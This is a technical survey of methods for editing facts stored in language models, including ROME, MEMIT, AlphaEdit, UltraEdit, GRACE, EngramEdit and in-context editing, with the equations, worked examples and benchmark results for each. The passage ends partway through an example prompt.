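In ROME a constant multiplying C cancels. Here it decides how heavily the old outputs count against the new ones, so someone has to choose it. Meng and colleagues multiply the average of kkᵀ over sampled text by about 15,000. The price of the softer condition is easiest to see with a single fact, for which the formula reduces to

$$Dk = \frac{e}{1+e}\,R, \qquad e = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

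so the layer closes only part of the gap. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, e is 1.25 and the fraction is five ninths. The output for the edited key moves from (1, 1) to (2.11, 1) instead of (3, 1), while the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.22 instead of 0.4.

MEMIT makes up much of the shortfall by editing several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing suggested. For each fact, a gradient search much like ROME's finds a vector that would produce the new answer if placed at the last subject token after layer 8. MEMIT then edits layer 3 to cover a sixth of the distance to that vector, layer 4 to cover a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which has to cover the rest. Spreading the edit across layers keeps the change to each matrix small, and Meng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. The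 model has to run again after each layer is edited, because a change to layer 3 alters the keys that reach layers 4 to 8.

The table gives their results for 10,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, with the same lenient scoring as in the original ROME tests.

| Method | New answer beats old | Same, reworded | Neighbours keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
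| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text, despite its respectable scores here. MEMIT also scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, where the new answer must be the model's top choice, MEMIT's edit success was 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays. The 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours, partly because the code ran the gradient searches one after another.

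### Why later edits undo earlier ones

All 10,000 facts were added to an unedited model in one batch. In a deployed system, corrections arrive over months, and each batch modifies weights that earlier batches have already changed.

One source of trouble is that keys overlap. ROME's small example shows the effect. After the first edit, the matrix returned (3, 1) for the key (1, 1) as intended, but its output for the rare key (0, 1) had moved to (1.6, 1). Suppose the operator notices and edits that key back to (0, 1). The formula gives

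$$W'' = \begin{bmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}-1.6\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.4&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The repair is exact, but the output for (1, 1) has dropped from (3, 1) to (1.4, 1), which erases 80% of the first edit. Each edit would have passed a test run immediately after it was made.

Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, prove a bound on this kind of interference. The error that other edits cause in the output for fact j is at most

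$$\sum_{t \neq j} \|\delta_t\| \cdot |k_t^{\top} A\, k_j|$$

where δ is the change in output that an edit aims for and A is an inverse of the key statistics, much like C⁻¹. The bound is zero only if the keys are orthogonal in the sense that A defines. They derived it for pieces of one long text written together, but separate facts with similar keys should interfere in the same way. Two facts about one subject are the extreme case. An operator who updates the president of the United States and later the vice-president writes twice under almost the same key.

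The weights also drift as edits accumulate, because nothing in ROME's or MEMIT's equation pulls a matrix back towards its original values. The software then computes each new gap R on a model that earlier edits have distorted. A fact can get lost even if no edit overwrites it. An edit to layer 3 changes the keys arriving at the layers above, which may then look up an older fact under a slightly different key from the one used to store it. MEMIT recomputes keys within a batch, but not those from earlier batches.

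*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT by writing 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. MEMIT caused the model to forget just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME did, and a single MEMIT edit was less likely to suddenly destroy the model. However, MEMIT's edit success was lower than ROME's, and its score for neighbouring subjects declined continuously.

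How bad this gets depends on the model. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods by making 2,000 edits in sequence. After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J gave the new CounterFact answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.6% of cases, but the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 did so in only 65.7%. On zsRE, Llama 3 gave the desired answer 34.6% of the time, down from 37.0% before editing.

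### AlphaEdit: writing where stored facts are not

Fang and colleagues address this by letting an update act only in directions that the stored keys don't use. If DK₀ = 0, then (W + D)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's outputs for all the old keys don't change.

To find those directions, the software takes the eigenvectors of C. An eigenvalue of zero means that no sampled key has any component along that eigenvector. With the zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix

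$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

is a projection, which removes from any vector the part that lies in used directions. AlphaEdit sets D = D̃P and chooses D̃ to minimise

$$\|(W + \tilde{D}P)K - V\|^2 + \|\tilde{D}P\|^2 + \|\tilde{D}PK_p\|^2$$

where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the update small and the last discourages it from disturbing those edits. The solution is

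$$D = RK^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + KK^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

P depends only on the model and the layer, so it can be computed once and reused for every later edit. The vectors in V still come from a gradient search for each fact, as in MEMIT.

Two dimensions are again enough for an example. Suppose every stored key lies along the horizontal axis, so that P keeps only the vertical part of a vector. Take W as the identity, a new key (1, 1) and a wanted output of (3, 1). With no earlier edits, the formula gives

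$$P = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W + D = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The old key (1, 0) still returns (1, 0). The new key returns (2, 1), halfway to the target, because one term keeps the update small. Without that term, it would return (3, 1). The edit would do nothing for a new key that lay entirely along the horizontal axis, because that key would have no vertical part.

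Facts missing from the sample aren't fully protected. In the same picture, the output for a known fact with key (0.9, 0.3) shifts by 0.3 if the sample leaves that fact out. Fang and colleagues build the sample from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which can't cover everything a model knows. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as unused, which makes the protection approximate even for facts in the sample. A penalty discourages changes to earlier edits but doesn't guarantee that they are preserved.

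This probably explains why AlphaEdit's results fall short of its theorem. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, but neighbouring subjects kept their original answers in only 67.9%, down from 89.5% before editing. That is still far better than MEMIT's 51.6%. On zsRE, edit success was 94.5%.

### AlphaEdit in other hands

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code in batches of 100 edits. After 2,000 edits, their scores for edit success, generality and neighbouring subjects were nearly the same as those in the original paper on all three of its models. They also got 99.8% edit success on Qwen2.5-3B, which Fang and colleagues hadn't tried.

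With the same lenient scoring, edit success was 45% on Gemma-2 and 49% on Phi-3. Gemma-2 has a normalisation step that rescales the MLP layer's output, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this invalidates an equation that assumes the edit's change passes through unaltered. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because, even before editing, the model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability in a check where a working model should have separated them. The fault may therefore lie in the test rather than in AlphaEdit.

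They then went on to 10,000 edits. The table gives the share of CounterFact edits for which the new answer beats the old.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan interpret the middle column as a common limit, perhaps the point where the unused directions fill up. GPT-J's results make that hard to accept, because a model whose edits have all failed at 5,000 shouldn't recover nearly all of them at 10,000. Its scores on other tasks also showed no collapse in between. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact, but the drop at 5,000 could equally be one.

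The losses in general ability are more convincing because they built up over many checkpoints. Llama 3 8B started with the highest scores and lost the most. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, its F1 score fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1, with the sharp decline starting around 5,000 edits. GPT-J lost far less on both, though its MMLU score was low from the start. Llama 3 8B also got worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Editing facts could therefore weaken a model's refusals even when no edit targets them.

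The edited models were already writing incoherent text at 2,000 edits, well before 5,000, even though their edit scores matched the published ones. Comparing two probabilities would never have revealed this problem. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text. When they replaced that code, the unedited models returned to sensible scores, but the edited models stayed incoherent. They couldn't establish whether the cause was another fault in the code or the editing itself.

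### UltraEdit: one backward pass per fact

AlphaEdit needs about six seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, so two million edits would take over four months. UltraEdit, which Gu and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, saves most of that time by dropping the search for a target vector.

For each fact, UltraEdit runs the model forward on the question and the new answer, and records h, the hidden state that enters a chosen matrix at the answer's position. A single backward pass then gives g, the gradient of the error with respect to that matrix's output. h indicates which inputs the edit should apply to, and g indicates which way the output should move. Because h is taken at the answer's position, nobody has to mark the subject in the question.

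The raw numbers vary greatly in scale, and they drift as edits change the model. UltraEdit therefore joins h and g into one long vector z and standardises each component:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the facts edited so far, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After N facts, a new batch of n facts with average z̄ updates the mean by

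$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{n}{N+n}(\bar{z} - \mu)$$

and a similar rule updates σ. If a component averaged 2 over the first 100 facts and 4 over the next 100, its running mean becomes 3. The software stores only these running totals and can discard the old facts.

Splitting ẑ again gives the standardised parts h̃ and g̃. The wanted change in output for a fact is

$$t = -\eta\,\|\tilde{h}\|^2\,\tilde{g}$$

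with the step size η set to one millionth. The minus sign moves the output in the direction that lowers the error, and ‖h̃‖² gives more weight to facts with an unusually strong hidden state. With the hidden states h as the columns of H and the wanted changes t as the columns of T, the update minimises ‖DH − T‖² + ‖D‖², which gives

$$D = TH^{\top}(HH^{\top} + I)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's equation with T in place of R, H in place of K and the identity in place of C. Gu and colleagues argue that leaving out C loses nothing, because normalisation makes the statistics of the old keys close to the identity. Their algorithm doesn't quite match this argument, because H contains the raw hidden states rather than the standardised ones, and the running averages come from the edited facts rather than from the model's other knowledge.

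UltraEdit is "training-free" only in that it has no training loop. Ordinary training on one fact would change the matrix by −η times g hᵀ, and UltraEdit rescales and reshapes a step of that kind. Editing two million facts in batches of 100 takes 20,000 gradient-based weight changes in a row, which looks a lot like one pass of training over a large dataset. The difference is that an equation sets each change and the software uses each fact once.

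### What the two million edits show

Gu and colleagues built a set of over two million question-and-answer pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote all of them into several models. After the last edit, Llama 3 8B scored 83.5% for edit success and 79.1% for generality, up from about 27% before any edits. These figures come from exact-match scoring, which checks whether the model's top prediction matches the target.

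Gu and colleagues also report 78.1% "specificity", meaning accuracy on questions unrelated to each edit. The unedited model scored 27.2% on a 20,000-fact sample of the same set. Editing shouldn't have taught the model the answers to truly unrelated questions. A likely explanation is that the model learned the style of the dataset, whose answers include "belgie" for Belgium. Another is that some of these questions overlap with other edits. In either case, the score is a poor measure of locality as defined here, which requires answers to stay the same.

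Scores on zsRE were much lower under a stricter test, in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged the text that the edited models wrote. The table compares edit success under this test with exact-match scores, which were measured after 20,000 edits.

| Model | UltraEdit, exact match | UltraEdit, judged | AlphaEdit, exact match | AlphaEdit, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.3 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
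| Llama 3 8B | 90.1 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.0 | 32.7 | 16.3 | 0.1 |

On Llama 3, AlphaEdit does better than UltraEdit once someone reads the answers, although UltraEdit still scores higher on unrelated questions (40.1% against 24.6%). Some of UltraEdit's failures are odd mixtures, such as "malwet", which one edited model gave for a birthplace that the dataset spells "kuwet".

The speed and memory figures are better supported. Gu and colleagues report edits more than seven times faster than the previous best method, using less than a quarter of the graphics memory. They could edit a seven-billion-weight model on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, timed UltraEdit at 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit and 0.22 for RLEdit, which trains a second network beforehand. At UltraEdit's rate, two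 million edits take about 39 hours.

Models also seem to keep their general ability through many more edits with UltraEdit. After 20,000 zsRE edits, Gu and colleagues found Llama 3 almost unchanged on MMLU and on tests of sentiment and inference, and slightly better at recognising paraphrases. AlphaEdit and fine-tuning had done significant damage by then. Ma and colleagues saw the same contrast on five language tasks up to 30,000 edits. Neither group measured general ability after two million edits.

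### What the running normalisation does

Ma and colleagues investigated why UltraEdit and RLEdit keep working over many more edits than other methods. Both methods standardise their gradients with running statistics, a technique called lifelong normalisation.

In their account, part of each gradient is common to all edits, for instance a general push towards short answers, and part is specific to the fact. If the common part stayed in, every batch would move the weights the same way and the movements would add up. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the common part. Dividing by the running spread then keeps any one direction from dominating, and the ‖D‖² term in the equation limits the size of the change. Successive updates should therefore be limited in size and nearly orthogonal.

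Near-orthogonality slows the drift of the weights as updates accumulate, but doesn't stop it. If T updates of equal size all point the same way, their sum is T times as long as one of them, but if they are orthogonal it is only √T times as long. For the 20,000 batches used to make two million edits, that is a factor of about 141 instead of 20,000.

Small updates, in turn, change the distribution of gradients only a little, so the running averages used for normalisation remain accurate for the next batch. Ma and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated mean shrinks towards zero as edits accumulate, assuming that the drift in the gradient distribution dies down fast enough. They can't observe that drift directly, so they checked the drift of the running estimates instead, which fell quickly and stayed low.

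Their measurements fit this explanation. Across 20,000 zsRE edits in GPT-J, the cosine between consecutive UltraEdit updates stayed close to zero, meaning the updates were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3, the size of UltraEdit's updates stayed bounded while AlphaEdit's grew steadily. UltraEdit's later edits also worked better when the model had already received the earlier ones than when editing started halfway through the sequence, whereas with ROME and MEMIT, earlier edits make later ones work less well.

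The ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time, are weaker evidence than they appear. Gu and colleagues found that edit success, averaged over three models, fell from 84.5% to 36.2% without normalisation, but it was also 36.2% before any editing. Ma and colleagues' test on Mistral has the same feature, with 39.13% after editing without normalisation and 39.14% before editing. The edits had done nothing, presumably because a step size of one millionth is far too small for raw gradients. Neither test shows whether a larger step could replace normalisation. Gu and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from an ablation that kept the normalisation but stopped updating its statistics. This severely damaged the models, reducing edit success to 1.1% and accuracy on unrelated questions to 0.07%.

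From this analysis Ma and colleagues derived StableEdit. It runs practice edits first, so the averages are reliable when the real sequence begins, and it removes correlations between the components of the gradient. On zsRE in Mistral, edit success rose from 85.3% to 87.4%. In the timing test on Llama 3 8B, StableEdit took 0.10 seconds per edit. Practice edits on medical facts worked about as well as practice edits from the target dataset. The UltraEdit scores in Ma and colleagues' main comparison are identical to Gu and colleagues' own to two decimal places, so they aren't an independent rerun, but the timings and the measurements of the updates are new.

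### GEDIT and the cost of editing one fact at a time

The newest test varies the batch size, which most earlier work held fixed. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits in sequence, in batches of 1, 20 and 200, and averaged the results over three different orders. They counted an edit as successful only if the target was the model's top prediction.

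AlphaEdit's results depended heavily on batch size. When CounterFact facts were written into Llama 3 8B one at a time, its scores for edit success, generality and locality all fell to zero within the first 2,000 edits. Fang and colleagues had made 2,000 edits to the same model with excellent results, but in 20 batches of 100. AlphaEdit's scores improved quickly as the batches got larger. An operator who can wait should therefore collect corrections and write them together.

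Liu and colleagues' method, GEDIT, changes MEMIT's equation in two ways. It finds the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys (85%, for example) and forbids changes along them. It penalises changes along the remaining directions according to how much ordinary keys vary along them.

GEDIT also adjusts the strength of the penalty for each edit. A layer closes only e/(1 + e) of the gap, as in the formula for a single fact, and e depends on the key. With one fixed penalty, edits with a low e tend to fail, while those with a high e succeed but do more damage to other facts. GEDIT sets the penalty so that e is the same for every edit. If e is 2, for example, the layer always closes two thirds of the gap.

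Liu and colleagues report that GEDIT stayed stable at all three batch sizes on both CounterFact and zsRE. Its components also help older methods. Adding the protected directions to AlphaEdit raised edit success from zero to 77.8% in the one-at-a-time test on Llama 3.

Damage to other facts remained severe under this scoring. Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 14.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects. After 10,000 single edits with AlphaEdit, it correctly answered 3.6%, or 4.2% with the protected directions added. GEDIT took about 12 hours to make the 10,000 edits, or roughly four seconds each. The main comparison doesn't include UltraEdit, so it doesn't show whether UltraEdit's much faster edits would succeed under the same strict scoring.

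## Facts kept in a memory beside the model: GRACE and lookup tables

Memory methods keep edits in a separate store, which software checks while the model runs. Unlike ROME and its successors, they don't change the model's matrices. An entry that doesn't match the input has no effect, so a store can grow without the gradual damage that AlphaEdit causes. The hard part is deciding which inputs each entry should apply to.

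An entry has no effect on inputs it doesn't match, so a store can grow without the gradual damage that AlphaEdit causes. The hard part is deciding which inputs each entry should apply to.

### GRACE's codebook

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, a paper they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, attached such a store to one layer of a frozen model and called it a codebook. Each entry has three parts:

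- The key k is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the question that needed correcting.
- The value v is the vector that the layer should output instead.
- The radius ε sets how close a new input must come to the key for the entry to apply.

For a new input, software takes the vector h that enters the layer and finds the nearest key, kᵢ. The layer then outputs

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \varepsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

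where f is the original layer and ‖h − kᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. In models that write from left to right, GRACE takes h from the last token of the prompt and replaces the output only there.

Like ROME, GRACE uses gradients to find v. It starts from a random vector and adjusts it over 100 steps until the model gives the right answer. GRACE then stores the vector as it is, without having to fit it into a matrix as ROME does. An edit to GPT-2 XL took 0.13 seconds.

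### How radii grow, shrink and split

Every new entry starts with the same radius, ε₀, which the operator chooses. When another correction arrives, the software measures its distance d from the nearest existing key and does one of three things:

- If d is greater than that entry's radius plus ε₀, it adds a new entry with radius ε₀.
- If d is smaller and the answer is the same, it adds no entry and increases the old entry's radius by ε₀.
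- If d is smaller and the answer is different, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that they no longer overlap.

Suppose ε₀ is 1 and the first edit makes a model complete "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" with "Bilbao". The operator then corrects a rewording, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", whose vector lies 1.4 away. The answer is the same, so the first entry's radius grows to 2 and covers both wordings. That radius also covers "The twin city of Portsmouth is", which lies 0.6 away, so the model answers "Bilbao" there too. When the operator corrects that question, the first entry and the new one both get a radius of 0.3. The Pittsburgh rewording has no key of its own and now lies outside both radii, so the model no longer applies the correction to it.

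Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that GRACE loses edits when it shrinks radii this way. Merging does save space on some datasets. Hartvigsen and colleagues stored 1,000 zsRE edits to T5, a question-answering model with 60 million weights, in 137 entries. The model then scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions, while its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. But the 1,000 edits were 200 questions, each supplied by the operator in five wordings. On GPT-2 XL, where every correction was a different sentence, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries.

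### Why no single radius works

The Pittsburgh and Portsmouth prompts come from Rizwan and colleagues, who found that the unrelated prompt is often closer to the edit than the true paraphrase is, because it shares more words with the edit. The distances in this table are invented to illustrate the consequences.

| Prompt | Should the edit apply? | Distance | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
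|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twin city of Pittsburgh is | Yes | 0 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The twin city of Portsmouth is | No | 0.6 | Does not | Applies | Applies |
| Pittsburgh is a twin city of | Yes | 1.4 | Does not | Does not | Applies |

With a radius of 1.0, the exact question and the unrelated question fall inside, but the paraphrase falls outside. A radius of 0.5 excludes the unrelated question about Portsmouth but also misses the paraphrase, so it gives good locality and poor generality. A radius of 1.5 includes both, so it gives good generality and poor locality. A radius can get all three right only if the paraphrase is closer to the stored edit than the unrelated question is, and here it is farther away.

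In a test on CounterFact prompts, the unrelated prompt was closer than the paraphrase in 46% of cases for T5, 11% for Llama 2 and 10% for GPT-2 XL. Even when the paraphrase is closer, a radius that works for one edit may be wrong for another, and GRACE gives every edit the same starting radius. Rizwan and colleagues measured scores at both ends of the trade-off. MELO, the other method in the table, uses a similar codebook but trains LoRA matrices as its values.

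| Method, model and dataset | Locality | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE, Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GRACE, T5, CounterFact | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| GRACE, T5, zsRE | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| MELO, GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 0.4% | 100% |

On larger models, a GRACE edit mostly corrects the answer to the edited question but not to rewordings of it. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) made 1,000 zsRE edits to a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights. With GRACE, the model answered 99% of the edited questions correctly and its answers to unrelated questions all stayed the same, but it got only 5% of the rewordings right.

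Later methods try to improve the distances instead of the radius. Rizwan and colleagues train a small network that moves paraphrases closer to the edit and lookalikes further away. On Llama 2 this gave 86.9% locality and 90.6% on paraphrases, but training the extra network means the method doesn't meet the definition of training-free. Fang, Xie and Ran keep GRACE's layout but compare only the directions of the vectors, because they attribute much of the variation in length to the wording of the prompt. Before looking for a match, their method also moves the new input's vector slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles. They prove that repeating this step indefinitely would pull every input, even unrelated ones, towards the stored keys, so the method does it only once.

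In Llama 3.1, their method still scored above 89% for edit success, generality and locality after 50,000 zsRE edits. The locality result is less impressive than it looks, because zsRE's unrelated questions don't resemble the edits in wording or meaning, so we can learn little from it about Portsmouth.

### EngramEdit: changing entries in built-in tables

GRACE adds a store to a model that was trained without one, but some newer models have a store built in. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek, introduced one such design, called Engram. At each position, the model uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors in a large table and adds these vectors to its computation. The table has entries for short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, regardless of what the surrounding sentence means.

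Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, use these tables to edit facts. Their example edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If each word is one token, the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" activates three entries at the end of her name:

- "Danielle Darrieux"
- "of Danielle Darrieux"
- "tongue of Danielle Darrieux"

A different wording may activate only the first, so EngramEdit has the model write four rewordings of the prompt before the edit. It then uses a gradient search like ROME's, with at most 25 steps, to find one vector, δ. Adding δ to what the tables supply makes the model answer "English" for the original prompt and all four rewordings.

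The remaining step is to divide δ among the entries. Let A be a matrix with a row for each wording and a column for each entry, containing 1 where the wording activates the entry and 0 elsewhere. The rows of B contain the wanted change for each wording, and the rows of U the changes to the entries. EngramEdit minimises

$$\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

which has the solution

$$U = (A^{\top}A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^{\top}B$$

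where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties λ. The penalty is higher for short or common sequences, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. With the published settings and no adjustment for frequency, the penalties are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06 for sequences of two, three and four tokens. For a single wording, the formula gives the two-word entry 8% of δ, the three-word entry 31% and the four-word entry 57%.

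Now suppose five wordings have only "Danielle Darrieux" in common. The shared entry's part rises to 31%, because changing it helps all five at once. A new wording that activates only that entry therefore gets almost four times as much of the wanted change as before. In the experiments, using the rewordings raised generality on CounterFact from 75.0% to 97.0%.

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, edit success was 99.5%, and the model gave the old answers for neighbouring subjects in 85.2% of cases, compared with 86.8% before editing. MoEEdit, the strongest method they tried that changes the model's other weights, had nearly the same edit success but scored 67.1% for generality and 63.5% for neighbours. After 5,000 edits with EngramEdit, the model kept over 96% of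 its average score on six general tasks.

EngramEdit's CounterFact results rely on the same lenient scoring as ROME's. The neighbour test uses questions about other people, so it can't detect unwanted changes to other facts about the person edited. Such changes are possible because the entry for "Danielle Darrieux" is active in every question about her, including those about her films or birthplace. ROME has the same weakness, and EngramEdit uses ROME's safeguard, a penalty on changes to how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a".

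### Kim's table model and its edit layer

Kim's table model, published in November 2026 in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, also has built-in tables, but edits to the model are stored outside them. A program designed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon filled the tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text, without any gradient steps. The tables make up 97% of the model's stored bytes. Ordinary training then produced a network of 103 million weights that reads them.

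Many of these tables predict the next token from the last one to five tokens. Kim found that writing new facts into them fails because those tokens usually belong to the question template and don't include the subject. EngramEdit avoids this problem by making its change at the subject's name. Kim instead adds a three-step edit layer outside the tables.

A single forward pass creates a record, which contains the subject's tokens, the answer's tokens and a key. The key is the model's internal vector at the point where the answer should begin. Creating a record takes about 12 milliseconds on one T4 graphics card and needs no gradients.

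Second, the software checks two conditions before the model writes each token. The subject must appear word for word in the last 64 tokens, and the cosine between the current vector and the key must be at least 0.93. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The first condition would keep a Pittsburgh record from applying to Portsmouth, however close their vectors are. The second separates a question about Pittsburgh's twin city from one about its mayor.

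Third, if both conditions hold, the software raises the score of the answer's first token to 1.5 above the highest score of any token, and does the same for each following token until the answer is complete. Because scores are logarithmic, this makes each token about 4.5 times as probable as the one that previously ranked highest. A model that always writes its most probable token will therefore give the stored answer. A chat product that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities could still give the old answer, about 18% of the time if only two tokens were plausible.

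Kim made 10,000 edits in sequence from *WikiBigEdit*, a benchmark built from real changes to Wikidata. The model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases with exactly the right text, and 98.2% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Perplexity changed by 0.003%. With fine-tuning or LoRA, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the edits, and its perplexity rose above 1,000.

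A matching record supplies the answer, so these scores mainly measure how well the matching works. The paraphrases presumably keep the subject's name, since the record can't apply without it. A record for "the United States" won't apply when a user asks about "America", or when a user names the country at the start of a long message and asks about its president 100 tokens later. An editor could add a record for each common alias, but not for pronouns.

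### Which models can use these methods

GRACE can be added to any transformer if the operator can read and replace the vectors at one layer. This is possible for models with downloadable weights. If a commercial model is available to outsiders only through an API, its owner could use GRACE but they could not.

EngramEdit needs a model with n-gram tables, and most existing models have none. If tables are added, the rest of the model has to learn to use what they return. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes several new table designs that have to be trained together with the model, although one, TF-Engram, builds its phrase memories without training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have tables, but a gate that depends on the context controls each entry's influence. Changing an entry can also change its gate, so the equation above no longer holds exactly. Cai and colleagues derive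 an approximation for this case but report experiments only on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has no such gate.

Kim's complete system has to be built from scratch, starting with the tables. The edit layer looks easier to transfer, because it uses only internal vectors and output scores, which every transformer has. But Kim's results come from a very small network, and the threshold of 0.93 may not suit another model. GRACE did well on a model with 60 million weights but missed nearly all paraphrases on models a hundred times larger.

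### Listing, removing and auditing edits

After a thousand MEMIT edits, nobody can look at the matrices and list the facts that changed. With an outside store, the operator can count the entries, record which one affected each answer and delete any that turn out to be wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that an operator can detach the codebook and undo edits without affecting the model. GRACE's keys and values are vectors, however, so the operator needs to store the original questions beside them to have a readable list. Kim's records contain the subject and the answer as tokens, which a person can read, change or delete.

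An edit is simple to remove only if it has its own entry. GRACE's 137 entries for T5 covered an average of 7.3 edits each. One entry supplied the answer to five wordings of a question about which war Carlos W. Colby fought in, and deleting it would undo all five corrections. The operator may want that when the wordings all ask the same question, but GRACE can also merge different questions that have the same answer.

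EngramEdit stores its changes separately from the original tables, with one running total for each edited sequence. Cai and colleagues tested removal by switching off the changes for one fact at a time, which on average meant fewer than five of the 9,253 changes. Of 5,850 prompts that had favoured the new answer, 5,228 stopped doing so. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes had no effect on any of the 5,850 prompts. After 5,000 edits, however, 433 facts shared at least one changed sequence with another fact, and removing a shared total removes part of every edit that contributed to it. Of the 49 edits that had failed on their own question, 48 were for facts in this group.

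Conflicts also arise when a fact changes twice. Suppose an operator uses GRACE to correct the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" and must correct it again after the next election. The new key is identical to the old one, so the distance d between them is zero, and the published algorithm sets both radii to d/2, also zero. An entry applies only when the distance is strictly smaller than its radius, so neither entry can apply, and the model returns to the answer it gave before any editing. The operator would have to delete the old entry first. The method of Fang, Xie and Ran keeps the old entry and adds the new one, leaving two identical keys with different answers. Kim's edit layer replaces the old record when the subject and relation are the same.

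The store also adds work to every call, including the great majority unrelated to any edit. With about 4,500 entries, GRACE made T5 1.32 times slower. The delay stayed the same as the codebook grew because the hardware compares an input with all the keys at once, but only while the keys fit in memory. Built-in tables add less delay. Their addresses depend only on the tokens, so software can fetch the entries before the model uses them, and *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* reports a negligible delay.

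The weights never change, so the old answer remains in the model. The model gives that answer whenever a query isn't matched to its stored edit, and anyone who copies the weights without the store gets the unedited model.

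## Facts given in the prompt: in-context editing and the Grok incident of May 2025

An entry in GRACE or in Kim's edit layer overrides the model's computation whenever it matches. In-context editing adds text to the prompt without changing the weights, so the model computes its answer from both that text and what it learned in training. The model may fail to use the text, or use it where it doesn't apply.

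### IKE: a new fact with worked examples

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, introduced IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing. They tested it mainly on models that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. If such a model reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then meets a question about the Louvre, it may simply copy "Rome" again. IKE therefore includes examples of when a new fact matters and when it doesn't. A shortened prompt might look like this:

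```
New Fact: The Colosseum is in the city of Madrid.
Prompt: The Colosseum is in the city of Madrid.

New Fact: Big Ben is in the city of Oslo.
Prompt: Tourists who want to see Big Ben travel to Oslo.

New Fact: The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of Lima.
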